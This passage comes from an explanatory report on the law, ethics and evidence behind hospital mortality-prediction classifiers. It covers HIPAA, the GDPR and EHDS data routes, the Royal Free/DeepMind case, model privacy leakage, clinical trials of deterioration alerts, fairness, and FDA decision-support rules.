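A limited data set is often the best fit when an outside group is developing a prognostic classifier, because it keeps the dates. According to HHS, the federal health department, a hospital can share one for research, public health or health care operations. Archived guidance from OCR, the department's civil rights office, says the hospital's data use agreement with the recipient must state the permitted uses, limit who receives the data and require appropriate safeguards. The recipient must also agree not to identify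 or contact the patients.

The safe harbor list is simple to apply but removes details a developer may want. Exact dates must be removed, though the developer can replace them with intervals, such as death on day 12 after admission. All ages above 89 are combined into one group, which loses some detail about patients who are especially likely to die. Free-text notes are hard to clean because a name or a recognisable story can appear anywhere in them. An expert can approve a version that keeps more detail, but must judge what other data the recipient could link it to.

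### Quality improvement or research

HIPAA counts quality assessment and improvement as health care operations, as long as their main purpose is not to produce generalizable knowledge. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to such knowledge. The same work can therefore count as either operations or research, depending on its purpose.

If staff at the example hospital build a classifier to decide which of their own wards need an extra nurse at night, the work probably counts as health care operations, so they can use identifiable records without the patients' authorization or a board's waiver. If they use the same records mainly to find out whether the method works in hospitals generally, they are doing research and need one of the other routes. Publishing the results does not by itself make the work research, because hospitals also publish accounts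 of quality improvement.

A hospital has an incentive to call its project quality improvement rather than research, because only research requires an outside check. The risk to patients' privacy is the same under either label. Someone other than the project's leader should therefore decide which label applies and record the reasons. They should revisit the decision if the project's purpose changes, for example when the hospital decides to sell the classifier.

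An outside developer can handle identifiable patient records for a hospital's operations under a HIPAA contract called a business associate agreement. The developer may not simply reuse those records to build products for other customers. However, the agreement can allow it to de-identify them, and HIPAA does not restrict what it does with the de-identified copies. A hospital's lawyers should look for this clause, because it can let the developer use the hospital's data to train other products.

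### The GDPR and the European Health Data Space

The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and it separately requires a lawful basis, such as consent or a public task. The exceptions most relevant to a classifier are explicit consent, providing or managing health care, public health, and scientific research. The last two depend on EU or national law that contains suitable safeguards. Member states can add their own conditions for health data, so a project may need consent in one country but not in another.

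Researchers should use anonymous data if these are good enough, and otherwise pseudonymised data if possible. Data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the patients by means reasonably likely to be used. The hospital has to judge this case by case, because there is no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers. Large-scale use of health data also calls for a written risk assessment before the project starts.

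The European Union's European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) will give outside developers another route to hospital records. Hospitals will have to supply data for approved projects, and the regulation names training, testing and evaluating algorithms among the permitted purposes. A developer applies to a national health data access body and explains how it will use the data, what benefit it expects and what safeguards it has. If the body grants a data permit, the developer works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which it can download only non-personal data.

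Getting access to the data can take eight months, or 14 if the access body uses both of the extensions it is allowed. The body has three months to decide, the hospital has three months to deliver the data, and the body normally has two more to make them available. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The data must be deleted from the environment within six months after the permit expires, so a developer that expects to retrain its model later should plan for these limits.

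Permit holders may not use the data for marketing, to set insurance premiums or to make decisions that harm the people described. Trying to re-identify a patient can bring a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The Regulation also requires a developer that makes a significant finding about a patient's health to tell the access body, which tells the hospital, which informs the patient or her doctor under national law. Patients can ask not to hear such findings. But a patient can be warned only if somebody can trace the record to her, and the access body must supply anonymised data, which can't be traced, whenever these are enough for the project. A developer that needs pseudonymised data has to justify the request, and being able to warn patients may not count as a justification if the classifier could do without the codes that link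 records to patients.

Patients will be able to opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. An opt-out does not affect permits the access body has already issued, and it has no effect if nobody can identify the patient's record in the dataset. Member states may let public bodies use opted-out data for purposes such as public health or important research. The details will vary between countries. *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (2026), from the joint European project TEHDAS2, is meant to help the access bodies put the right into practice.

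Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. Those for genetic and other molecular data, clinical trial data and some other categories apply from 26 March 2031. Although the Regulation generally applies from 26 March 2027, that does not mean a developer can get a permit then. A hospital that trains a classifier on its own patients' records will still rely mainly on the GDPR and national law, and the new opt-out covers only secondary use under the Regulation.

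### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Britain's best-known failure involved Streams, an app that warned doctors at the Royal Free hospitals in London about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to the High Court's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), the Royal Free signed an agreement in September 2015 with Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind was to build the app. In October the Royal Free sent DeepMind up to four years of past records and switched on a live feed of new ones. The records covered about 1.6 million people and could include names, addresses, test results and some free-text notes. Nobody told the patients, asked their permission or gave them a chance to opt out.

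Streams used a standard NHS decision tree, not AI, to assess changes in blood creatinine, a measure of kidney function. But the agreement also covered support for detecting deterioration "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In November 2015 a research ethics committee approved a plan to use machine learning to predict kidney injury and general deterioration. Google and DeepMind said they never pursued this wider project and used the records only for Streams.

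The hospital argued that sharing the records was part of direct care, for which British law can treat a patient's consent as implied. Fiona Caldicott, the official adviser on the confidentiality of health data, disagreed. She wrote in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished technology will be used for it. On that view, a silent trial of a classifier on identifiable records is not direct care either, because nobody uses the output to treat patients.

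In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken four data-protection principles. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the regulator was not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records. DeepMind had designed the app with made-up data, and one of its doctors later estimated that the clinical tests used the records of only 200 to 300 real patients. Google and DeepMind offered that figure in their defence, but it also gives reason to ask why DeepMind needed so many records before the app was ready.

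The regulator imposed no fine. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) says the regulator asked the hospital to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters did the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital had not breached its duty of confidence. Caldicott wrote to the regulator to disagree.

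Good security does not make up for the lack of a legal basis. DeepMind had encrypted the transfer and kept the servers in locked cages, and DeepMind (2017) stressed that the hospital had stayed in control of the data and that nobody had raised concerns about security. Hospitals that build their own classifiers without an outside company can make the same mistakes. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes that the main failings would have applied even if the Royal Free had tested the app itself.

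The hospital could lawfully have held back the historical records until the app was ready, tested the app on a small group of patients who had agreed, and given DeepMind anonymised data for anything else. If it needed identifiable records without consent, it could have applied for support under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which can set aside the duty of confidence for medical purposes when consent is impracticable.

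### Why the patients' claim failed

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He dropped his first claim, under data-protection law, in January 2022, after the Supreme Court had rejected a similar mass claim against Google. He then sued for misuse of private information, a claim that requires a reasonable expectation of privacy and misuse that reaches a certain level of seriousness.

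In May 2023 the judge struck out Prismall's claim because of the form it took. A representative action in England requires everyone in the group to have the same interest, so Prismall had to leave out individual circumstances and rely on the least that had happened to any member. The judge considered a hypothetical patient who had visited the hospital once for nothing sensitive, whose record might not mention the condition, who suffered no distress and who might already have made the visit public. She held that this patient had no realistic prospect of success or of more than trivial damages.

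The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in December 2024. The judges accepted that patients normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024). But some patients publish the same information on social media, so the expectation is not universal, and that was enough to defeat a claim on behalf of everyone.

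Neither court found that the sharing was lawful, and the *Dinerstein* case in Chicago also ended without a ruling on whether the exchange was allowed. The High Court judge said she was not deciding whether some patients would have a claim if they sued individually. Someone whose psychiatric or HIV records DeepMind had received might well have done better. But few people will pay for a lawsuit over a loss of privacy that caused them no financial loss, so in practice enforcement depends heavily on regulators.

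### What a trained model gives away

A model can reveal information about its training records even if the records themselves are never released. In a membership inference attack, someone who already knows a patient's details tests whether the model's predictions about her are unusually confident, which suggests she was in the training data. This matters far more if the data cover only an HIV clinic than if they cover every inpatient. In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to make the model reproduce patient details he does not already know.

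Most of the recent evidence concerns large models. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) devised tests for models trained on structured hospital records and tried them on a publicly available one. The tests are meant to separate knowledge about a particular patient from general medical patterns, such as the fact that people on insulin usually have diabetes. The model revealed more when the attacker already knew more about the patient. In January 2026, MIT News quoted one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that there is very little risk if an attacker must first know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests.

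Language models trained on clinical text are more worrying. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li and colleagues, 2025) examined models adapted to medical text, including more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, and found more memorization than studies of general-purpose models had reported. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference on a clinical question-answering model and found limited but measurable leakage.

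These laboratory tests do not show how often anyone attacks a hospital's model. A classifier like Duke's has no notes to reproduce, but it can still reveal whether a patient's record was in its training data, especially if it fits that data too closely. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring a minimum number of patients in each branch of a decision tree, limiting how many queries a user can make and rounding the risks shown to users. They can also train with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any single record, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat, often most for small groups of patients.

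Under the European Health Data Space, developers may take only non-personal data out of the secure environment, so an access body will have to decide whether a trained model is anonymous enough for them to take out.

### Security duties

A hospital that has permission to use patient records must still protect them. American and European law have four duties in common, although the details differ.

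Only people who need the records for the project should be able to open them, each with their own account. Cios and Moore included procedures for ending access when an employee leaves. Hospitals can easily forget to do this for temporary researchers.

The system should log who opened which records, and someone should review the logs. The European Health Data Space requires secure environments to keep access logs for at least a year and undergo regular audits.

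A contract with an outside company that processes patient records, called a business associate agreement in the United States and a processing contract in Europe, should limit the company to the agreed purpose, bind its subcontractors and require it to report breaches.

HIPAA requires a hospital that discovers a breach of unsecured records to tell affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the federal health department within the same period, and often the local media. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation must also tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

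These duties also apply to copies on researchers' laptops, test datasets and stored model outputs. A spreadsheet of patients with their predicted risk of death, for example, is a sensitive health record.

### Consent and the patients it leaves out

Asking every patient for consent respects their wishes most directly, and it avoids the surprise that did so much damage at the Royal Free. But it can skew the training data, just as a property right could. Patients who are unconscious, confused or dying are often the hardest to ask, and their records are the most important ones for training a mortality model.

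Tu, Willison and colleagues (2004), in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network*, reported that nurses obtained consent from only about half of eligible patients in the registry's second phase. Of those who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not, or about 14% overall. A classifier calibrated to the consenting patients would therefore have underestimated the average risk of dying in hospital by about half.

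The bias is not always so large or so easy to predict. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records and found that patients who agreed differed from those who did not, but in no consistent direction. A developer therefore cannot apply a standard correction. If the hospital supplies the total number of deaths, the developer can adjust the average predicted risk, but this adds no information about the kinds of patients missing from the training data.

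Patients are entitled to refuse the use of their records, even if the classifier performs worse without them. But most people missing from a consent-based dataset have not refused; either nobody reached them or they were too ill to answer. Treating their silence as a refusal protects their privacy but makes predictions less reliable for later patients like them.

When a hospital trains a classifier on past records, it is usually better to give clear public notice, offer an easy way to opt out and get approval from someone independent of the project. The hospital should count the opt-outs and check whether they are concentrated in particular groups. Individual consent is worth seeking when staff can realistically ask for it, and it matters more if identifiable records are going to a company, the data are genetic or patients would be surprised by the use.

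## Weighing the expected benefit of a prediction against its harms

Cios and Moore expected researchers to show some benefit before analysing patient records, even anonymous ones. Neither permission to use the records nor the accuracy of a classifier built from them establishes that benefit, because a prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts differently in response and the new action works. If doctors are already doing all they can for a dying patient, a correct alert does not help her, but it still counts as a success when accuracy is measured.

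### Net benefit

Most alerts in the example hospital are false, so the hospital has to decide how many false alerts it will accept for each correct one. The usual measure is net benefit, which *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* applies to a model that predicts whether liver cancer will return after a transplant:

Net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

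For a classifier that predicts death, TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who die, FP (false positives) is the number of flagged patients who live, and *N* is the total number of patients. The threshold *p* is the risk of death at which intervening becomes worthwhile.

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the harm of a false alert relative to the benefit of a correct one, where *p* is the lowest risk at which a clinician thinks an action is worth taking. If *p* is 10%, then among ten patients at that risk, the benefit to the one who would die equals the total harm and trouble to the nine who would live. Each false alert therefore cancels one ninth of the benefit of a correct one.

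The example classifier produces 800 correct and 1,900 false alerts among 20,000 patients, which gives these results:

| *p* | False alerts that cancel one correct alert | Net benefit of the classifier | Net benefit of flagging everyone | Classifier's yearly value, in correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.029 | −0.056 | 589 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.016 | −0.188 | 325 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | −0.001 | −0.357 | −14 |

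Flagging nobody always scores zero. A *p* of 0.1 suits a mild action, such as an extra visit from a senior nurse. At that value, the classifier scores the same as one that found 589 dying patients and raised no false alerts, so the hospital has a good case for deploying it if the visits help. At 0.2, the classifier still scores above zero, but its score is little more than half as high, and the benefit has to outweigh costs that the formula leaves out, such as the licence fee.

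A *p* of 0.3 might suit a risky treatment. Here the alerts do slightly more harm than good, so the hospital should not deploy the classifier for that purpose at its present threshold. A higher threshold would flag fewer and sicker patients, and might do better.

The classifier is better than both flagging nobody and flagging everybody only if *p* is between about 1.2% and 29.6%. The lower limit is the death rate among unflagged patients. If an action is worth taking at a lower risk than that, the unflagged patients should get it too. The upper limit is the positive predictive value. If an action is worth taking only at a higher risk than that, an alert is not enough reason to act.

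The value of *p* cannot be calculated, because it expresses a judgement about harms and benefits. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tried values from 5% to 20%, which are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* recommends basing the choice of intervention on an economic evaluation and asking the people affected what they find acceptable. A hospital should at least choose *p* before it sees the results, so that it cannot pick a value that favours the product.

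The net benefit calculation also assumes that the action works. If responding to the 589 alerts in the table saves no lives, the hospital has gained nothing. Testing whether the response works requires comparing patients treated with and without the predictions.

### Predictions that prompt a conversation

Some of the most careful trials test predictions of death meant to prompt conversations rather than prevent deaths. According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026), predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in that field, and one purpose is to get doctors to talk with patients about what lies ahead. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested such a system at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. They wanted more "serious illness conversations",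 which are structured discussions of what patients understand about their illness and what they want from treatment.

A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week who had the highest predicted risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out.

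The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients and used a stepped-wedge design, in which all clinics start with usual care and switch to the new system at different, randomly assigned times. The share of high-risk patients' visits that led to a conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. Manz and colleagues could not separate the model's effect from that of the emails and texts. Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, so the reminders probably changed the clinicians' habits in general.

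The evidence that patients were better off is weaker. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. Among those who died, the share who received cancer drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Among flagged patients alone, it fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. Hospice use, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not clearly change, and the team did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

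### Alerts about deteriorating patients

Deterioration alerts are meant to save lives, so deaths are the obvious outcome to measure. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) studied a classifier that the health system Kaiser Permanente introduced at 19 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, the classifier estimated each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reached 8%, it alerted nurses working remotely, who checked the patient's record and contacted the hospital's rapid-response nurse.

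The hospitals switched the system on at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays with live alerts to 28,462 in which the patient reached the threshold but the hospital had no alerts yet. Within 30 days, patients had died in 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second. After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the alerts, equivalent to about 520 fewer deaths a year.

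The study was not a randomised trial. Managers chose the order in which most hospitals started using the alerts for practical reasons, and the records showed no consistent change in what staff did for patients after an alert. Escobar and colleagues therefore could not rule out that a wider change in the hospitals' culture had saved the patients.

Randomised trials have since given mixed results. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that relies on nurses' charting, because nurses record more about patients who worry them. The classifier shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red mark. The trial randomly assigned 74 units in two American health systems to use it or not, and covered 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the display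 and 0.95% without, or one death avoided for every 250 patients.

These rates include a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event, so they leave out patients who were unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and later died there. Units with the display had a 25% higher rate of unexpected transfers to intensive care, so part of the difference in deaths may come from how the team counted deaths.

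*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. A model used electrocardiograms to estimate patients' risk of death and warned some of the physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

A trial at the University of Virginia found no benefit from displaying patients' risk trends. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, displayed the trends for some beds and not others. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients towards them. Keim-Malpass and colleagues had to drop these patients from the analysis, so the trial is weak evidence for or against a benefit.

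The most recent review, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 28 randomised trials. For alerts based on predictive models, the pooled odds of death were 22% higher than with usual care, but the plausible range was from 39% lower to more than double. Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in this estimate. The estimate also excludes the CONCERN trial, which included both ordinary wards and intensive care units. For that trial, they report a corrected reduction in length of stay of about 4% with the display, compared with about 9% in Rossetti and colleagues' first analysis.

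Studies without randomisation tend to report better results, and some have obvious weaknesses. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) found that patients who were reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert had about half as many cardiac arrests as those who were not. But a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert, before anyone has reassessed her, may be counted in the second group however good the system is.

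Even choosing which outcome to measure can be difficult. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals introduced alerts based on a deterioration score from the record-system company Epic. Calls to rapid-response teams rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, as the hospitals had intended. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, counted such calls as a bad outcome, along with intensive-care transfers and cardiac arrests, and linked their model to a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the combined rate. A call can mean either that staff caught a problem early or that they failed to prevent it, so deaths are easier to interpret.

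The New Jersey study compared patients before and after the change, so other changes over the same period may have affected the result. One of its senior authors, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". If he is right, a hospital that buys the same software but doesn't have the response teams should not expect the same result.

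### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Epic also supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a classifier for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

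Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with different inputs and a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a model installed now would perform.

In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported that the Epic model's discrimination was 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance for those made before doctors had begun testing or treating for it. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

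A model with mediocre accuracy can still help if it speeds up treatment. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the Epic warnings to doctors and pharmacists, and patients typically received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. But as Yin and colleagues point out, the pharmacists were part of the intervention, so the faster treatment cannot be attributed to the model alone.

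Developers can check how early their alerts come. For a model that predicts death after a stem-cell transplant, *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026) reports that the alert came more than a week before death for 66% of correctly flagged patients and less than three days before for 13%. The model also flagged five of 14 patients who died without going to intensive care, which suggests that it was not merely picking up on doctors' existing concern, though 14 patients are too few to be sure.

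### Missed patients and ignored alerts

A patient whom the classifier misses may be worse off than if the hospital had no classifier, because staff may be reassured by the absence of an alert. Misses are common. The Kaiser model had a sensitivity of 49%, and 622 of the 1,417 patients who died during the Pennsylvania trial had not been on the high-risk list. Neither study found that unflagged patients were harmed. At Kaiser their death rate hardly changed, and in Pennsylvania they had more conversations than before. A hospital that cut back its ordinary checks because it had a classifier could not assume the same result.

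False alerts take time from other patients. If each of the example hospital's 2,700 alerts needs 15 minutes, staff spend 675 hours a year on them, 475 of those on patients who would have lived anyway. After enough false alerts, staff may stop responding even to the correct ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. In one study cited by Escobar and colleagues, frontline nurses largely ignored an automated warning score.

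Kaiser's remote nurses protected the ward staff from this, but Kaiser spread the cost of employing them over 21 hospitals. A single hospital may not be able to afford them, so it should work out who will answer the alerts before deciding how many to allow.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction of death can also help cause it, as it may have done for the patient who was refused an artificial lung machine. If doctors at the example hospital withdraw treatment from 100 of the 1,900 flagged patients who would otherwise have lived, and all 100 die, the hospital will record 900 deaths among its 2,700 flagged patients. The positive predictive value will rise from 30% to 33% and the sensitivity from 80% to 82%, so the classifier will seem to have improved.

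Doctors knew before they had machine learning that a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Neurologists have warned for decades that withdrawing life support after a severe brain haemorrhage can make a poor prognosis come true. European guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before predicting whether an unconscious patient will recover.

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in discrimination means after deployment, at least in the simplified case that their proof covers. It depends on whom the hospital treated before:

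- If it treated everyone and now withholds treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, better discrimination is a sign of harm.
- If it treated no one and now treats those at high risk, better discrimination is again a sign of harm. Worse discrimination is a sign of benefit.
- If it treated everyone and now treats only those at high risk, better discrimination is a good sign.

They also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. If 30% of flagged patients died before the hospital used the alerts and 30% still do, the alerts have not reduced deaths. A hospital that treats falling accuracy as a fault could therefore switch off a model that is saving lives. To find out whether the model helps, the hospital needs to compare death rates among similar patients whose doctors did and did not see the prediction.

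Patients who received poor care in the past are most at risk of harm from a prediction. A model may correctly predict worse outcomes for them, and if doctors use that prediction to justify withholding an effective treatment, the neglect continues.

### Unequal errors and the wrong target

A classifier's overall sensitivity can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 4,000 of the example hospital's patients belong to a group whose doctors order fewer tests, and 200 of them die. The classifier flags 120 of these 200 (60%) and 680 of the 800 other patients who die (85%). Its overall sensitivity is 80%, but it is more than twice as likely to miss a dying patient in this group as one outside it.

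The hospital could lower the alert threshold for the smaller group. This would identify more of the patients in that group who would die, but it would also produce more false alerts, and two patients with the same predicted risk would get different treatment. When groups die at different rates, an imperfect classifier generally cannot be well calibrated in each group and also have equal error rates. The hospital has to decide which inequality matters more, within the laws against discriminatory tools. Missed patients are the main concern if an alert brings extra care, but false alerts are worse if an alert could lead doctors to withhold care.

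Predictions can also narrow gaps between groups of patients. In the Pennsylvania trial, the share of visits that led to a conversation rose from 0.9% to 5.2% among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and the effect was larger for them than for other patients.

Some classifiers are unfair because they are designed to predict the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score predicted each patient's future health care costs as a substitute for need. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

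Black patients had lower health care costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. Among patients who scored high enough to be selected automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 18% to 47%. The researchers then worked with the developer on a prediction target that combined health with costs, which reduced the bias by 84%.

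Death is a better-defined target than need, but the way hospitals record it can cause a similar problem. A model of deaths in hospital, like Duke's, counts a patient who goes home to die as a survivor. If patients in one group go home to die more often, the model will underestimate how ill they are. Readmission is also a flawed target, because it depends on whether a sick patient can get back to the hospital.

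### Should a predicted risk of death decide treatment?

*A Real-Time Early Warning System for Monitoring Inpatient Mortality Risk* describes an alert with two opposite uses. For most patients, it can be used to call a rapid-response team. For a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order, it can prompt staff to prepare the family and begin end-of-life care. The patient's wishes determine which response is right. People disagree much more about basing decisions on the predicted risk, for example when two patients need the last intensive-care bed.

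Supporters of using the prediction point out that hospitals have to ration beds anyway. Without a score, the choice depends on a doctor's impression, which nobody can check afterwards and which is often wrong. Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of their patients who will die within six to 12 months, according to research that Manz and colleagues cite. With a score, hospitals can apply the same rule to every patient, and they may save more lives if the bed goes to someone who can survive.

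The main objection is that a patient at high risk of death can still have much to gain. Suppose one patient's risk is 60% without the bed and 30% with it, and another's is 10% without it and 5% with it. The second has the better prognosis, but giving the bed to the first prevents six times as many deaths on average. Most prognostic classifiers estimate only one risk per patient, which is not enough to make this comparison.

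The same problem arises in deciding whether to operate. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* defines *p* as the risk of death at which withholding an operation is as good as performing it. But a model of deaths after surgery learns only from patients who had surgery, and their records cannot show how they would have fared without it.

Predicted risk of death alone seems an inadequate basis for rationing treatment. A hospital would also need an estimate of how much the treatment changes that risk, preferably from a trial. The case for using the prediction to start a conversation about end-of-life care is stronger, because the patient can still ask for full treatment. The prediction should never make withdrawing treatment the default.

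### Telling patients a prognosis they did not ask for

A classifier can produce a prognosis for every patient in the hospital, including those who have never asked for one. The case for telling these patients is that they may be basing decisions on false hopes. A patient who knew that she probably had months to live might refuse another round of chemotherapy, put her affairs in order or visit her family. If her doctor waits for her to ask, she may never learn that she has reason to. Most patients with cancer die without a recorded discussion of their goals. In an earlier trial that Manz and colleagues cite, giving clinicians a guide to such conversations reduced patients' anxiety and depression.

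However, some people do not want to know their prognosis, and nobody can take it back once they have heard it. The prediction may also mislead them. By the end of the Pennsylvania study, 65% of the patients on the high-risk list were still alive. Someone who hears that she is at high risk may give up a treatment that would have helped, or rearrange her family's life around a death that does not come when expected.

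The doctor can respect both concerns by first asking how much the patient wants to know. If she wants an estimate, the doctor should explain it as a range of possible outcomes and tell her what relevant information about her the model lacks. Whether the doctor must also mention that software produced the estimate is a separate legal question. The Pennsylvania system allowed this approach because it sent prompts only to clinicians and listed patients as people who might benefit from a conversation.

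Prompting patients directly is harder to defend. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes a trial with 166 clinicians and about 5,500 patients, in which some patients will receive prompts of their own. These patients all have a high predicted risk of dying within six months, so any who find out how the clinic chose them will learn a prognosis they did not ask for.

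### When withholding a model does harm

If the Kaiser estimate is right, delaying the alerts by a year at all 19 hospitals would have led to about 520 more deaths. Supporters of early deployment can fairly say that choosing to wait for better evidence also harms patients, even if nobody can identify them. They can add that hospitals routinely change staffing and procedures on much weaker evidence.

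Those who would delay deployment reply that nobody yet knows whether a given classifier will help in a given hospital. The range of effects in Yin and colleagues' review includes both a large benefit and a large harm. If a hospital has too few staff to answer alerts, the alerts may only draw attention away from other patients. Once a hospital has built its routines around a system, the system is hard to remove or test properly.

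This dispute is sharpest in silent trials, because the predictions are withheld from doctors who could still help the patients. The Pennsylvania team ran its model silently during the control periods, and the ethics board waived consent because it considered the risk minimal. The usual defence of withholding predictions is that nobody knows whether they help. This defence weakens as favourable evidence accumulates, and it is also weak if a researcher happens to see that a patient is in immediate, treatable danger. The hospital should decide before the trial who will look at the predictions and when they must call the ward.

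Introducing the classifier in stages, in random order, avoids much of the conflict. Kaiser had too few implementation teams to start everywhere at once, and many other hospital groups will be in the same position. Some patients then have to wait, whatever order the managers choose. Choosing the order at random need not make the wait any longer, and it gives much better evidence of whether the classifier saves lives.

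## Finding out which regulations apply to the classifier

A hospital that decides to introduce a classifier needs to know which regulators have authority over it. That depends more on what its developer intends it for, how quickly clinicians are supposed to act on it and who built it than on how the model works. A model that predicts death within 30 days can avoid most device regulation in the United States but still need a certificate from an outside assessor in the European Union.

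### Four criteria in American law

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Congress made an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 for some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exception. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

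1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

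Whether a prognostic classifier meets the first criterion depends largely on how often the measurements are taken. A single blood pressure reading is medical information and a stream of readings is a pattern, but the FDA accepts that there is a continuum between the two. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern, whereas hourly heart rate and oxygen readings do. Vital signs recorded every four hours on a ward fall somewhere in between, and the FDA gives no cut-off.

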